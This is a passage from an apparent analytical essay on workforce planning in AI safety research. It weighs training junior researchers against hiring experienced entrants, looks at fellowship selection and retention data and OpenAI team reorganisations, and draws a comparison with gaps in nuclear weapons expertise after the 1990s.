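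Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They conclude that the model was wrong, but so large a surprise is also a reason to check the measurement carefully, which is difficult here. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and that their attempt to explain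 the model's error is highly preliminary.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports strong progress towards the company's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI wants the system to work under human supervision and advance both deep learning and alignment. That is a less demanding milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, and it would leave work for people who can supervise research. By the target date, a junior researcher hired now would have had about 15 months to learn to do that.

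The last column below applies the original payback assumptions to a junior who starts in December 2026.

| Milestone | Date | Condition | Junior's net contribution by then, in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | During 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | −0.6 at the end of 2027 |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI's target) | March 2028 | Works under human supervision | −0.6 |
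| Automated coder (Kokotajlo's April median) | Mid-2028 | Not clearly stated at the time | −0.7 |
| Automated coder (80% likely by this date, according to Halstead) | January 2035 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | About +5.4, if the junior stays in the field |

Evidence from daily work is less dramatic than the November forecast. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published that month, estimated that the company's agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. That is fast progress, but a research project takes months and includes deciding what the tasks should be. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the popular forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks with clear right answers, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much slower progress on messy real work.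 He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario implied.

Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt a date in early 2027, but a weaker reason to doubt August 2029, which leaves nearly three years for the trend to continue or accelerate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down. A junior who starts now could easily not have time to do enough work to justify the supervision. None of these forecasts makes that certain, and a pause in development, which Lifland and colleagues call for, would give juniors more time.

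### Why not hire both?

Uncertainty about when the crucial events in AI will come is an argument for hiring mostly people who can contribute now while still training some juniors. Mowshowitz writes more generally that a plan for AI is bad if it needs time beyond 2027 or has no fallback in case those events come later.

The payback calculation supports training juniors more strongly than it first seems to. On the original assumptions, training a junior leads to a net loss of at most 0.7 researcher-years. If AI takes over research after ten years instead, the same junior contributes a net 7.3. If the only possibilities are that AI takes over after two years or after ten, the expected benefit is positive as long as the ten-year case has more than about a 9% chance. An employer could therefore think that AI will probably replace researchers by the end of 2028 and still be right to train somebody.

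A year of research now may be worth much more than one in the 2030s. In the two-year case, the lost work comes just before AI systems take over research, when findings about how to train and control those systems might matter enormously. In the ten-year case, there is time to train people later, and each of them will matter less in a larger field. With even odds, early work would have to be about ten times as valuable as later work to cancel the benefit of hiring the junior. If the two-year case has an 80% chance, early work would need to be only about 2.6 times as valuable. People who take the November forecasts seriously could reasonably believe that.

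But if employers stop training juniors until forecasts of AI progress become clearer, and progress then turns out to be slow, the field will later lack the experienced researchers those juniors would have become.

A simpler argument for hiring senior researchers first is that the field already has plenty of juniors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an expectation that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026, about twice McAleese's estimate of the field's full-time workforce in 2025. Even someone who wants a balanced mix could conclude that the next hire should be experienced. This argument doesn't depend on a particular view of AI timelines, and it seems stronger than the one that does. Hiring senior researchers first does make the graduates' position worse, since they still need supervised jobs to become mid-career researchers.

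The best mix of junior and senior researchers for a single employer can also differ from the best mix for the field. An AI company with hundreds of researchers can train 20 juniors without depending on any one of them. For a non-profit with four staff and a year of funding, even one junior would be a large share of the team, and the organisation may not exist in August 2029. It could sensibly hire only researchers who already work independently, while a funder supports junior posts elsewhere.

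That non-profit's approach can't work for every employer, because organisations that hire from one another don't reduce the overall shortage. AI companies can find some new safety researchers among their own staff. OpenAI's documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing researchers moved from other work. These researchers already know how to run a research project, but they may not know which safety questions are worth asking.

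## The case for recruiting experienced people from other fields

Many people outside the AI companies also already know how to run a project. Machine-learning researchers have run hundreds of experiments. Security engineers look for weaknesses an attacker could use, and safety engineers work out in advance how an aircraft or a reactor could fail. Professors have supervised doctoral students, and civil servants have drafted and negotiated regulations. If enough of these people joined AI safety as experienced entrants (people who come to it after an established career in another field), it would have a mid-career group without waiting three years for juniors to develop.

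AI safety is so small that modest numbers of experienced people from other fields would make a difference. In the cohort model, 73 suitable hires in each of two years were enough to prevent the dip after a hiring halt. Other employers have also already paid for these people's training.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post from 2026, urges organisations to pick people by their track record and approach them directly. Its author thinks a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach these recruits enough about AI safety. That seems plausible for an accountant or a press officer, but too optimistic for someone who will have to choose research questions.

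### What transfers and what entrants have to learn

Engineering experience transfers well to at least some safety jobs. Engineers who build safety methods into an AI company's products have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS's interviewees said this takes senior software skills, which people typically acquire over years in industry. They also said, as Russinovich and Hanselman do, that experienced engineers can catch AI agents' mistakes, so industry experience may be worth more now that agents write so much of the code.

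Government experience transfers to governance work. Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so reading can't replace having done the job.

Skills in managing people and running projects are useful almost anywhere. According to *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, organisations with 10 to 30 staff particularly wanted managers and communicators in 2024. Skills in statistics and experimental design also carry over from any quantitative science.

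People from other fields still have to learn AI safety's problems, its literature and part of its research taste. A good biologist already knows how to scope a project and when to abandon one, but knowing which result would make an AI system safer is a separate skill. The people MATS interviewed considered research taste perhaps the hardest thing to teach.

Research on scientists who change subject gives some idea of how much the move might set them back. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* compares papers by how far they depart from their authors' usual work. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields* reports that 7.4% of the papers closest to an author's usual work were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the papers furthest from it. The penalty held at every career stage, so senior researchers don't seem to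 be exempt. The difference was much smaller when each researcher's papers were compared with one another. Papers close to the researcher's usual work were 2.1% more likely to be highly cited, and papers far from it were 1.8% less likely.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) suggests that the study neglected the benefits of changing direction and that its findings could have other explanations, such as the timing of rewards. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper reduces risk. The study gives good reason to expect weak first papers from experienced entrants, but much less reason to expect them to stay behind.

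### How long three people took

In *AI Chased Me from Academia*, the theoretical physicist Mike Winer describes his move from academia to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a process that took between two and three years. ARC is a safety organisation with a reputation for unusually abstract work, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). In 2023 a friend there gave Winer a long reading list. He then visited for a week, worked on a mathematical problem and couldn't explain what it had to do with AI safety. He took a post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and spent much of 2024 on machine-learning theory with a mathematician's group nearby. ARC invited him for a short visit in April 2025 and ten weeks that summer, and offered him a full-time job towards the end. He split his time between the two employers for a semester, then chose ARC in December.

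Much of Winer's physics carried over, including the replica trick, a method from statistical physics, but his choice of questions didn't. He says academics didn't receive his Princeton papers especially well and that the papers are no use for alignment. One of the world's leading physics institutes had hired him, and he was working on neural networks, but he still spent about a year on the wrong questions. He did learn machine-learning theory that nobody at ARC had formal training in.

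Cameron Holmes built software products in finance for over a decade and led a team of product managers before he became a research manager at MATS in January 2025. He planned the move over several years while he had a full-time job and a family. An experimental neuroscientist who had worked towards a professorship for more than ten years wrote, after a year of full-time technical safety research, that they should have moved sooner. Working in the field for a year doesn't mean the neuroscientist could do independent research by then, and these examples include only people who succeeded.

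ARC put less into Winer than the length of his transition suggests. He had spent only about three months there before the job offer, and he did most of his learning while Princeton institutions supported him. For the field's supervisors, how much time a newcomer spends asking them questions matters more than how long ago the newcomer became interested.

### The 2026 interview study

The fullest account of the barriers comes from two professionals who were trying to enter AI safety themselves. In 2026 they spoke to a handful of organisations, then interviewed 18 experienced candidates and 7 organisation leaders or talent practitioners. The interviewees said the field asks for experienced applicants, receives many of them and still leaves posts open for months.

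One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Reading each for five minutes would take 56 hours, and one interviewee said a CV might get 30 seconds. A senior candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. Another found that the final interviewer wasn't familiar with the work they had submitted in earlier rounds.

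Three organisations said they had difficulty interpreting credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes a candidate had attended. Seven candidates could no longer justify the effort.

These candidates may be more frustrated than most, because many came forward after reading the interviewers' first article about the problem. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had found work in the field from those still trying, so the seven who reached that point can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

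Most of the posts were in operations, management, communications and similar work. Research employers can judge credentials more easily, since they can read a machine-learning paper or inspect a code repository. But the technical employers in MATS's interviews trusted joint work more than publications, so a good researcher whom nobody in the field has worked with probably faces a milder version of the same barrier. Long selection processes and unpaid preparation are likely to deter researchers too.

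The findings on learning time don't apply well to research. Several people in the first round said that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. One organisation described a very successful hire who had done so with no background in the field, in a role dealing with outside institutions. A reader of that article doubted that weeks would be enough without a great deal of individual mentoring, and Winer's experience suggests that the reader is right about research.

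### Why employers are cautious

Impressive CVs have misled employers. Hiring teams said in interviews that AI tools had made it easy to tailor a CV to the advert, and that some applicants couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own. One organisation gave work trials to candidates with strong operations backgrounds, and they did surprisingly badly. Someone with a less obviously relevant background did best, by setting priorities well, being thorough and judging independently. That result supports testing applicants properly rather than ruling out people from other fields.

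Bad hires set back research, especially at small organisations, but so do empty posts. A rough calculation shows when a faster search is worth the risk. Suppose a suitable person would produce one researcher-year of work annually. An eight-month search that always finds one loses 0.67 researcher-years. A two-month search loses 0.17, but some of the people it finds are unsuitable. In those cases, the employer takes six months to notice, loses another 0.5 researcher-years of output and 0.3 in supervision (20% of the time of someone whose work is worth three times as much), and has to repeat the search. On these assumptions, the faster search is better as long as fewer than about one hire in three is unsuitable.

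The calculation leaves out salaries and the harm that a bad hire can do to colleagues or to an organisation's reputation. Both factors favour the slow search, although no real search is perfect either. Caution seems sensible for a post that controls strategy or sensitive information, but much less so for an ordinary research post with a trial period.

Doubts about whether experienced recruits share the field's aims are harder to quantify. In a reply to *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a sceptic defended some of the obstacles to entry because they filter for committed people, but accepted that family obligations can stop committed people too. A senior hire who thinks the risks are exaggerated could steer a team towards other problems, so an employer has reason to ask candidates how seriously they take those risks.

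Employers disagree about how much commitment to ask for. Some of those in the first round put commitment to the mission above everything else, while others thought that anyone willing to accept the pay had already shown it. Employers may also mistake unfamiliar vocabulary for a lack of concern. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety, although public health workers often have to make quick decisions with little information. A person's former employer is a poor test of their commitment. A long period without pay isn't much better, because it also selects for people with savings.

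### What puts candidates off

How attractive a fellowship's pay is depends on what a person already earns. Anthropic's fellowship stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, which would be a large rise for most postdoctoral researchers but a large cut for even a junior engineer at an AI company. The MATS winter stipend is much lower, equivalent to about $77,000 a year. A four-month fellowship is also a poor reason to leave a permanent job, particularly for a professor who can't easily get the old post back.

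Many candidates work unpaid before they receive a stipend. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) describes a career change that began with volunteering for two organisations. Its author wondered whether the system selects people who can withstand a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of the author's career mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income.

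*Challenges from Career Transitions* draws on more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior people. Successif, the free advisory service that ran the sessions and has an interest in encouraging career changes, reports that clients worry about money, location and family, and that people used to being experts suddenly feel they know very little. One client talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable role. Successif also warns that some clients study for too long because courses feel safer than applying for jobs.

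Losing standing in a field can matter even when the new job is a good one. Winer compared leaving physics to ending a sixteen-year relationship, and asked ARC to state in his contract that he was joining as a physicist. He had also tried to keep both jobs, in two cities and two time zones, and called it a nightmare. People who live far from the main hubs may face the problem of distance before they are hired, when an employer wants them to attend several days of work trials in person and they need a visa and time off.

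Few fellowships suit a person with 15 years' experience. Anthropic launched its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, focused on helping mid-career technical professionals move into safety research. For the January 2027 intake, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* describes it as an opportunity for recent or soon-to-be graduates. That wording may reflect the careers page's student audience, and the University of Chicago listing still welcomes people regardless of previous experience. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, notes that applicants need no publications or prior machine-learning experience. Experienced people can apply, but someone who has led a laboratory gets the same terms as a new graduate.

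### Do they relieve supervisors or add to their work?

They almost certainly add to it at first. Suppose an entrant takes 20% of a supervisor's time while learning the field, then supervises two juniors who each need 20% of a supervisor's time. If the learning period lasts L years, the entrant has given back as much supervision as they used after

T = L × (1 + 0.2/0.4) = 1.5L

This counts only supervision, and leaves out the research that anyone does in the meantime. The dates assume a start in December 2026.

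| Who joins | Time needing supervision | Supervision repaid after | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced entrant, close field | 6 months | 9 months | September 2027 |
| Experienced entrant, typical guess | 1 year | 18 months | June 2028 |
| Experienced entrant, distant field | 2 years | 3 years | December 2029 |
| Junior researcher | 3 years | 4.5 years | June 2031 |

The learning times for experienced entrants are guesses, since nobody seems to have measured them. If one entrant in three proves unsuitable and leaves after a year, the typical case takes 21 months instead of 18. Even the entrant from a distant field is well ahead of the junior. But training 20 entrants at once would take up four supervisors' full working time throughout the learning period, which would immediately strain a field short of supervisors.

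Experienced managers could help sooner if organisations split supervision into two jobs. The manager would handle matters such as planning, deadlines and personal difficulties, while the research lead would continue to judge the research questions and results. If the manager took over half of the supervision, a lead with four juniors would have three days a week for research instead of one, or two days while the manager was still learning.

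It is unclear from the 2026 interviews whether this division works. One participant argued that even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, while another argued that the necessary knowledge can be learned in weeks and that seniority matters more. Participants also described researchers who had become managers out of duty rather than because the role suited them, and these researchers would be the obvious people to relieve of management work first.

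How much help entrants need also depends on the organisation they join. When Winer first visited ARC, its agenda depended so heavily on its founder, Paul Christiano, that other staff had trouble explaining why a problem mattered. Winer's understanding faded once Christiano left the room. By the end of summer 2025, several people could explain the agenda to outsiders. Winer still had basic questions every few weeks, but someone other than Christiano could often answer them.

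## Whether training programmes produce lasting careers

People who enter the field with experience may become supervisors sooner than juniors do, but many more people enter through fellowships. Those fellows will form a mid-career group only if enough of them find supervised work afterwards and stay in it for about three years.

### Who gets in

An unsigned set of analyses describes the selection of MATS's summer 2026 cohort in unusual detail. The analyses almost certainly come from MATS or somebody working for it, because they draw on individual applications and *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* includes suggestions for the next cohort. They are closer to working notes than to a finished study, and some of the text is inconsistent with the tables beside it.

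*B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applications to MATS and 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%. First, a language model screened out about a tenth of the applicants. Language models then scored the rest on research skills, technical execution and soft skills, and 804 people advanced to apply to particular mentors, most of them because of their scores. Mentors ranked 189 of the 804. MATS offered places to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

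The selection process seems better at rejecting weak applicants than at ordering strong ones. In a random pair of empirical research applicants, one ranked by a mentor and one not, the ranked applicant has the higher score 82% of the time. That figure is high partly because mentors never saw most of the low scorers and so could not rank them. Among applicants whom mentors saw, it drops to 68%, where chance would give 50%. For 87 applicants who also took a work test designed by Anthropic, the score had almost no correlation with their test results (0.05), although selection had already removed most of the low scorers, which would hide part of any relationship.

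Other fellowships report lower acceptance rates. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, puts its own at around 3% and those of similar programmes at 1 to 5%. It had earlier estimated 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* These rates depend on how easy it is to apply. Pivotal has shortened its main application form, which now takes most people less than an hour. This could attract more applications and lower the rate without making the programme harder to enter.

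According to *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about a quarter of MATS's summer applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the relative gap was smaller, at 26% against 15%. Returning applicants may have improved, or the weaker ones may not have tried again. Either way, the field permanently turns away fewer people than the acceptance rates suggest, because one person can be rejected several times before getting in.

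### More fellows than openings

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026 but gives no basis for the figure. MATS probably accounts for about 300 of them, since its alumni count had grown by 185 by late summer and another cohort finishes in December. Pivotal's cohorts have about 25 people each. Reaching 2,000 would take another five or six programmes as large as MATS, so the estimate may well include many people on part-time or remote projects.

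The field had roughly 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025. It will gain about 260 jobs over the next year if technical work keeps growing by 21% a year and governance keeps adding about 130 people a year, its average from 2022 to 2025. If 10% of existing staff leave, as in the cohort model, another 110 jobs will open up. That makes about 370 openings, or one for every five to seven fellows.

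This ratio is probably too pessimistic, because some fellows go on to another fellowship, and people on part-time projects often have a degree to finish or a job to keep. The headcount also leaves out people, perhaps as many as it includes. Each row of the table adds one correction to those above it. The share of fellows not yet looking for full-time work is a guess.

| Correction | Fellows seeking work | Openings in a year | Fellows per opening |
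|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000–2,500 | 370 | 5.4–6.8 |
| One in nine takes another fellowship | 1,780–2,220 | 370 | 4.8–6.0 |
| A third of the rest aren't looking yet | 1,190–1,480 | 370 | 3.2–4.0 |
| The field is twice as large as the headcount | 1,190–1,480 | 740 | 1.6–2.0 |

Fellows outnumber openings even in the last row, and experienced people will take some of those openings. But the field may be growing faster than it did before 2025, which would make the shortage of jobs less severe.

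The size of the future mid-career group depends more on the number of openings than on the number of fellows. If fellows filled all 370 openings and 10% of them left each year, about 270 would reach mid-career three years later. Training another thousand fellows wouldn't raise that number unless employers also created more supervised jobs.

### How many stay

MATS's best-known retention figure is 80%. MATS applied it to alumni in general in its call for the summer 2026 cohort, but said in an announcement on an academic mailing list that it covered people who graduated before 2025. The newer figure, three quarters of those who graduated before 2026, is slightly lower, possibly because recent graduates are still looking for work or because the latest cohorts have had more trouble finding it.

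Neither figure is a retention rate over a stated time. If the alumni finished two years ago on average, MATS would get 80% whether a fifth of them never entered the field and the rest stayed, or all of them entered and about 10.6% left each year. Five years after the fellowship, 80% of the cohort would remain in the first case and 57% in the second. Much also depends on whether "working directly in AI safety" includes people on a six-month extension, doctoral students and fellows at another programme.

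The 80% figure can't apply to every fellowship unless the field is growing far faster than the estimates show. If 80% of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows joined the field, it would gain 1,600 to 2,000 workers in one year, more than the whole field had in 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also suggests that the overall rate is lower than 80%, particularly for short or remote programmes.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay presents this figure as a rough indication, because the work was done quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and no formal definition of a safety job. Several readers were surprised that the figure was so high.

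Clay could find only alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is between a third and a half of them. Those who have left the field have less reason to mention it. If only half of the missing alumni still work in AI safety, the share of all alumni who do falls to between 60 and 65%. But people in sensitive government or security jobs may keep their profiles empty, so some of the missing alumni are probably still in the field.

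The same profiles show that 11.1% of fellows took another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20% for ERA and 7% for MATS, so some people seem to use ERA as a step towards other programmes. The overall share will probably rise, because the dataset includes current participants who haven't had time to do another. Clay thinks repeat fellowships look inefficient. A commenter replied that a fellowship provides mentorship and money for changing career, and that some people need six months of that support instead of three. That's reasonable, but it doesn't cover people who take a second fellowship because nobody will hire them. The profiles can't show how many people are in that position.

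MATS's own alumni survey has more serious problems. MATS sent it out in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, equivalent to just over a quarter of the 446 alumni it counted a few months later. The results table covers 106 of the respondents. Its percentages imply that 101 of them, or 95%, worked at AI safety organisations, while the accompanying text gives "50–80%+". The table also implies that 86 worked at frontier AI companies, so at least 81 people would have to be in both categories. This is hard to believe because Clay found that most alumni still in the field work for non-profits. The table may contain a coding error, or the questions may have covered more than current jobs. Successful alumni were also more likely to respond, so even a corrected table would overstate retention.

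### Staying and advancing

A person can stay in AI safety for years without becoming a mid-career researcher. Someone who lives on short grants and successive fellowships counts as retained, but may get little of the sustained supervision that teaches people to run projects.

The clearest evidence of advancement is the number of alumni who have become founders. MATS says that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. These include Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs. Pivotal says a handful of its 129 alumni have founded organisations, including PRISM Evals, Catalyze Impact and Moirai. Judging by when Apollo and Timaeus began, the fastest founders took no more than about two years to start an organisation.

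Founders hold senior roles, but that doesn't mean they were ready for them. Someone who starts a three-person organisation soon after a fellowship may have little experience of supervising and nobody more experienced to ask. Several founders may also have started the same organisation together, so the 10% doesn't show how many new teams exist.

Much less is known about alumni who joined existing organisations. MATS and Pivotal publicise where their alumni work, but not how many now run projects or mentor fellows, or how long it took them. MATS probably has much of the information needed to find out. *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* draws on a tracker with 584 entries for fellows from earlier cohorts, including their papers and citations. Publications are a poor measure of independence, though. It would be more useful to record when each person first ran a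 project unsupervised and first supervised someone else.

The largest cohorts are also too recent to judge. Of MATS's 631 alumni, 185 were added to the count in 2026, and a fellow who starts a first research job this year will typically not reach mid-career until 2029.

### What fellowships change

A fellowship deserves credit only for its counterfactual effect, meaning the careers that wouldn't have happened without it. High retention can be a misleading measure of this effect. A programme that accepts only people already determined to work in AI safety will retain nearly all of them but change few careers, so a programme that takes undecided people may add more researchers to the field even though a smaller share of them stay.

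*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions a 2024 MATS report that points to a significant counterfactual effect. MATS also has a strong reputation. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, which MATS sponsors, introduced the programme as, by many accounts, the most impactful talent pipeline in the field. But that reputation could come from selecting strong applicants rather than from training them well.

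In the alumni survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. The most common answer was improved skills, but the other three, which are about being noticed and trusted, were given more often in total. Unlike better skills, which increase what the field can do, a better CV may only help one candidate get a job over another.

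A proper estimate needs a comparison group, and MATS could use its waiting list. Mentors thought the 63 people on it were good enough to rank, so they resemble the fellows more closely than ordinary rejected applicants do. MATS could decide in advance what counts as a safety job, survey both groups after one, three and five years, and look up people who don't answer. If 80% of the 126 people with offers and 60% of the waiting list stayed in the field, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. Pooling four cohorts of the same size would halve that margin.

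People on the waiting list aren't a perfect comparison group, because mentors presumably preferred the candidates they ranked higher. A lottery among candidates whom a mentor considers equally good would give a fairer comparison without reducing the number of places. Some people on the waiting list will join another fellowship, so the result would show what MATS adds beyond the alternatives, not what fellowships achieve as a group.

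Even a study that admitted fellows by lottery would not measure the effect on other candidates. Suppose a fellowship only improved fellows' CVs, and employers filled the same number of posts as before. Fellows would get more jobs, everybody else would get fewer, and the study would find a large effect even though the field had no more researchers. To rule this out, researchers would need to know whether employers create extra posts when good fellows are available, or leave posts empty when they aren't. MATS's interviews suggest that employers do leave posts empty, which makes it more likely that fellowships increase the number of researchers in the field.

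A programme needs to add only a few researchers to the field to make up for the mentors' time it uses. If each of 120 fellows takes two hours of a mentor's time a week for 12 weeks, the cohort uses 2,880 hours, or about 1.6 years of full-time work. If a supervisor's year is worth three of a normal researcher's, as assumed earlier, that time is worth nearly five researcher-years. The programme would make up for it by adding five people who each eventually contributed one researcher-year beyond the supervision they used. Five people are only about 4% of the cohort, a difference far too small to detect by comparing a single cohort with its waiting list. This estimate excludes stipends and staff costs.

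### Lost funders and broken-up teams

Careers can also end because a funder or employer withdraws. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had promised money to AI safety projects, collapsed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Independent researchers and small non-profits were the most exposed to the loss.

It's hard to tell how many people left as a result. The 2025 headcount uses each organisation's current staff numbers for every past year, so it wouldn't show a temporary fall in 2023. It lists 14 technical organisations founded in 2022, ten in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The dip in 2023 would fit a brief shortage of money after FTX, but the numbers are too small to be sure. MATS kept growing throughout the period, and Kidd discusses building it after FTX in an interview with Into AI Safety.

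Government jobs are not always more secure. In February 2025, news organisations reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI safety institute, was preparing to dismiss probationary staff. It is uncertain how many AI safety specialists lost their jobs. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, so dismissing them has the same effect as a hiring halt in the previous year or two. It can also remove experienced people who had only just joined the government.

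At AI companies, the best-documented disruption is at OpenAI. In May 2024 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, announced their departures (Fortune, 2024). Nearly half of the staff who worked on long-term risks left in the several months to August, according to an estimate by Kokotajlo, a former employee, in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). In October, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team and moving its staff to other teams.

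The reorganisations continued in 2026. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved all seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July as it merged safety with research. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding it. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks such as biology and cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), and nobody appears to have lost a job.

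The departures of 2024 and the reorganisations of 2026 probably affected careers differently. When senior people leave, the juniors who stay lose their supervisors, even if those supervisors keep working in the field, as Kokotajlo has. A reorganisation can keep everyone employed but separate juniors from the people who were teaching them. It doesn't necessarily reduce a company's safety work, and OpenAI's documented working time on safety grew during 2026. But a junior whose manager changes twice in a year may take longer to earn responsibility for a project.

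### Moves into capabilities work

Some fellows use what they learned to make AI systems more powerful. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the people in his dataset, around 30, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Not all of them do capabilities research, since these companies also employ lawyers, policy staff and security engineers. If Clay counted none of them as working in AI safety, they would make up more than a fifth of those who left the field.

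Whether fellowships increase this flow also depends on what these people would have done otherwise. Some would have joined an AI company anyway, and a fellowship may have drawn others away from capabilities work, as a commenter on Clay's post pointed out. Safety and capabilities work are also becoming harder to distinguish from outside. Now that OpenAI has merged safety with research, someone there could move between them without changing employer or job title, and a LinkedIn profile probably wouldn't show the move.

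## Nuclear and submarine engineering after long gaps in work

Few careers in AI safety are long enough to show how a missing cohort affects a field. Engineers of warheads, submarines and reactors have more experience of this. In the 1990s the United States stopped making new nuclear warheads, Britain went years without designing a submarine, and France started building no reactors after 1991. Employers cut jobs or didn't replace people who retired, then had to do the same kind of work again years later. Much of what these engineers know is tacit, so hiring halts should be more likely to do lasting harm in these fields than in most others.

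### Warhead designers in the 1990s

The United States carried out its last underground nuclear test in 1992. Congress worried about who would look after the remaining warheads, so it set up the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman, a retired admiral. Over a year, its members visited the laboratories and factories, met more than 1,000 staff in about 75 discussion groups, and collected 5,733 completed surveys.

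The eight sites had cut about 23% of their workforce since 1993 by hiring very few people and offering older staff incentives to retire early, as most companies would. From 1993 to 1996, Los Alamos, one of the two laboratories that design warheads, hired about 115 scientists and engineers for its weapons divisions and lost more than 400. Y-12, a factory in Tennessee that makes warhead components, hired 60 people and lost over 1,200.

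The missing cohort left the weapons workforce older than its peers. More than 34% of the staff were over 50, compared with slightly over 20% of American scientists and engineers generally. Among warhead designers, more than 60% were between 50 and 65. The commission found wide agreement that a designer needs at least five years beside experienced senior designers before working independently. If the older designers retired at 65 and their ages were evenly spread, about 4% of all designers would leave each year. A recruit who started in 1999 would be ready in 2004 at the earliest, when a fifth of the designers would have left. The laboratories still had time to train replacements, but only if they started soon.

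The halt had also made it harder to resume hiring. Many engineering students no longer knew of the laboratories as employers, and those who did didn't expect challenging design work there. Internships seemed among the best remedies. After being hired, some recruits spent long periods on unrelated work while waiting for security clearance, which delayed their training.

Other problems had little to do with the halt. Technology companies were offering high salaries, graduate enrolments had fallen in all eight technical subjects the commission examined, and the Department of Energy controlled pay and daily work so closely that some staff despaired. The commission concluded that the weapons programme needed action but was not in crisis.

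Two years later, the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) told the Senate that the programme had deep morale and personnel problems and kept missing its milestones. The panel also found growing deficiencies in the factories, so missing staff can't be the only cause of the delays.

It is even harder to establish whether the designers themselves got worse. Nuclear tests used to show them whether their judgment was sound. After 1992 they had only simulations, smaller experiments and one another's reviews, so a gradual loss of skill could have gone unnoticed. The Chiles Commission wanted the laboratories to find new ways to judge both their training and their designers' competence. The clearest damage appeared in the factories, where a failed batch is much easier to detect.

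### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is a material in some American warheads, and the government keeps its composition secret. Y-12 made it until 1989, and the government later dismantled the production plant. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead that needed new Fogbank.

The fullest public account of what happened next is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. The government had kept few records of how Y-12 made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone with expertise in making it had retired or left. NNSA knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks and had a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for practice, experiment in a small surviving pilot plant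 in the meantime, and consider a substitute that was easier to make.

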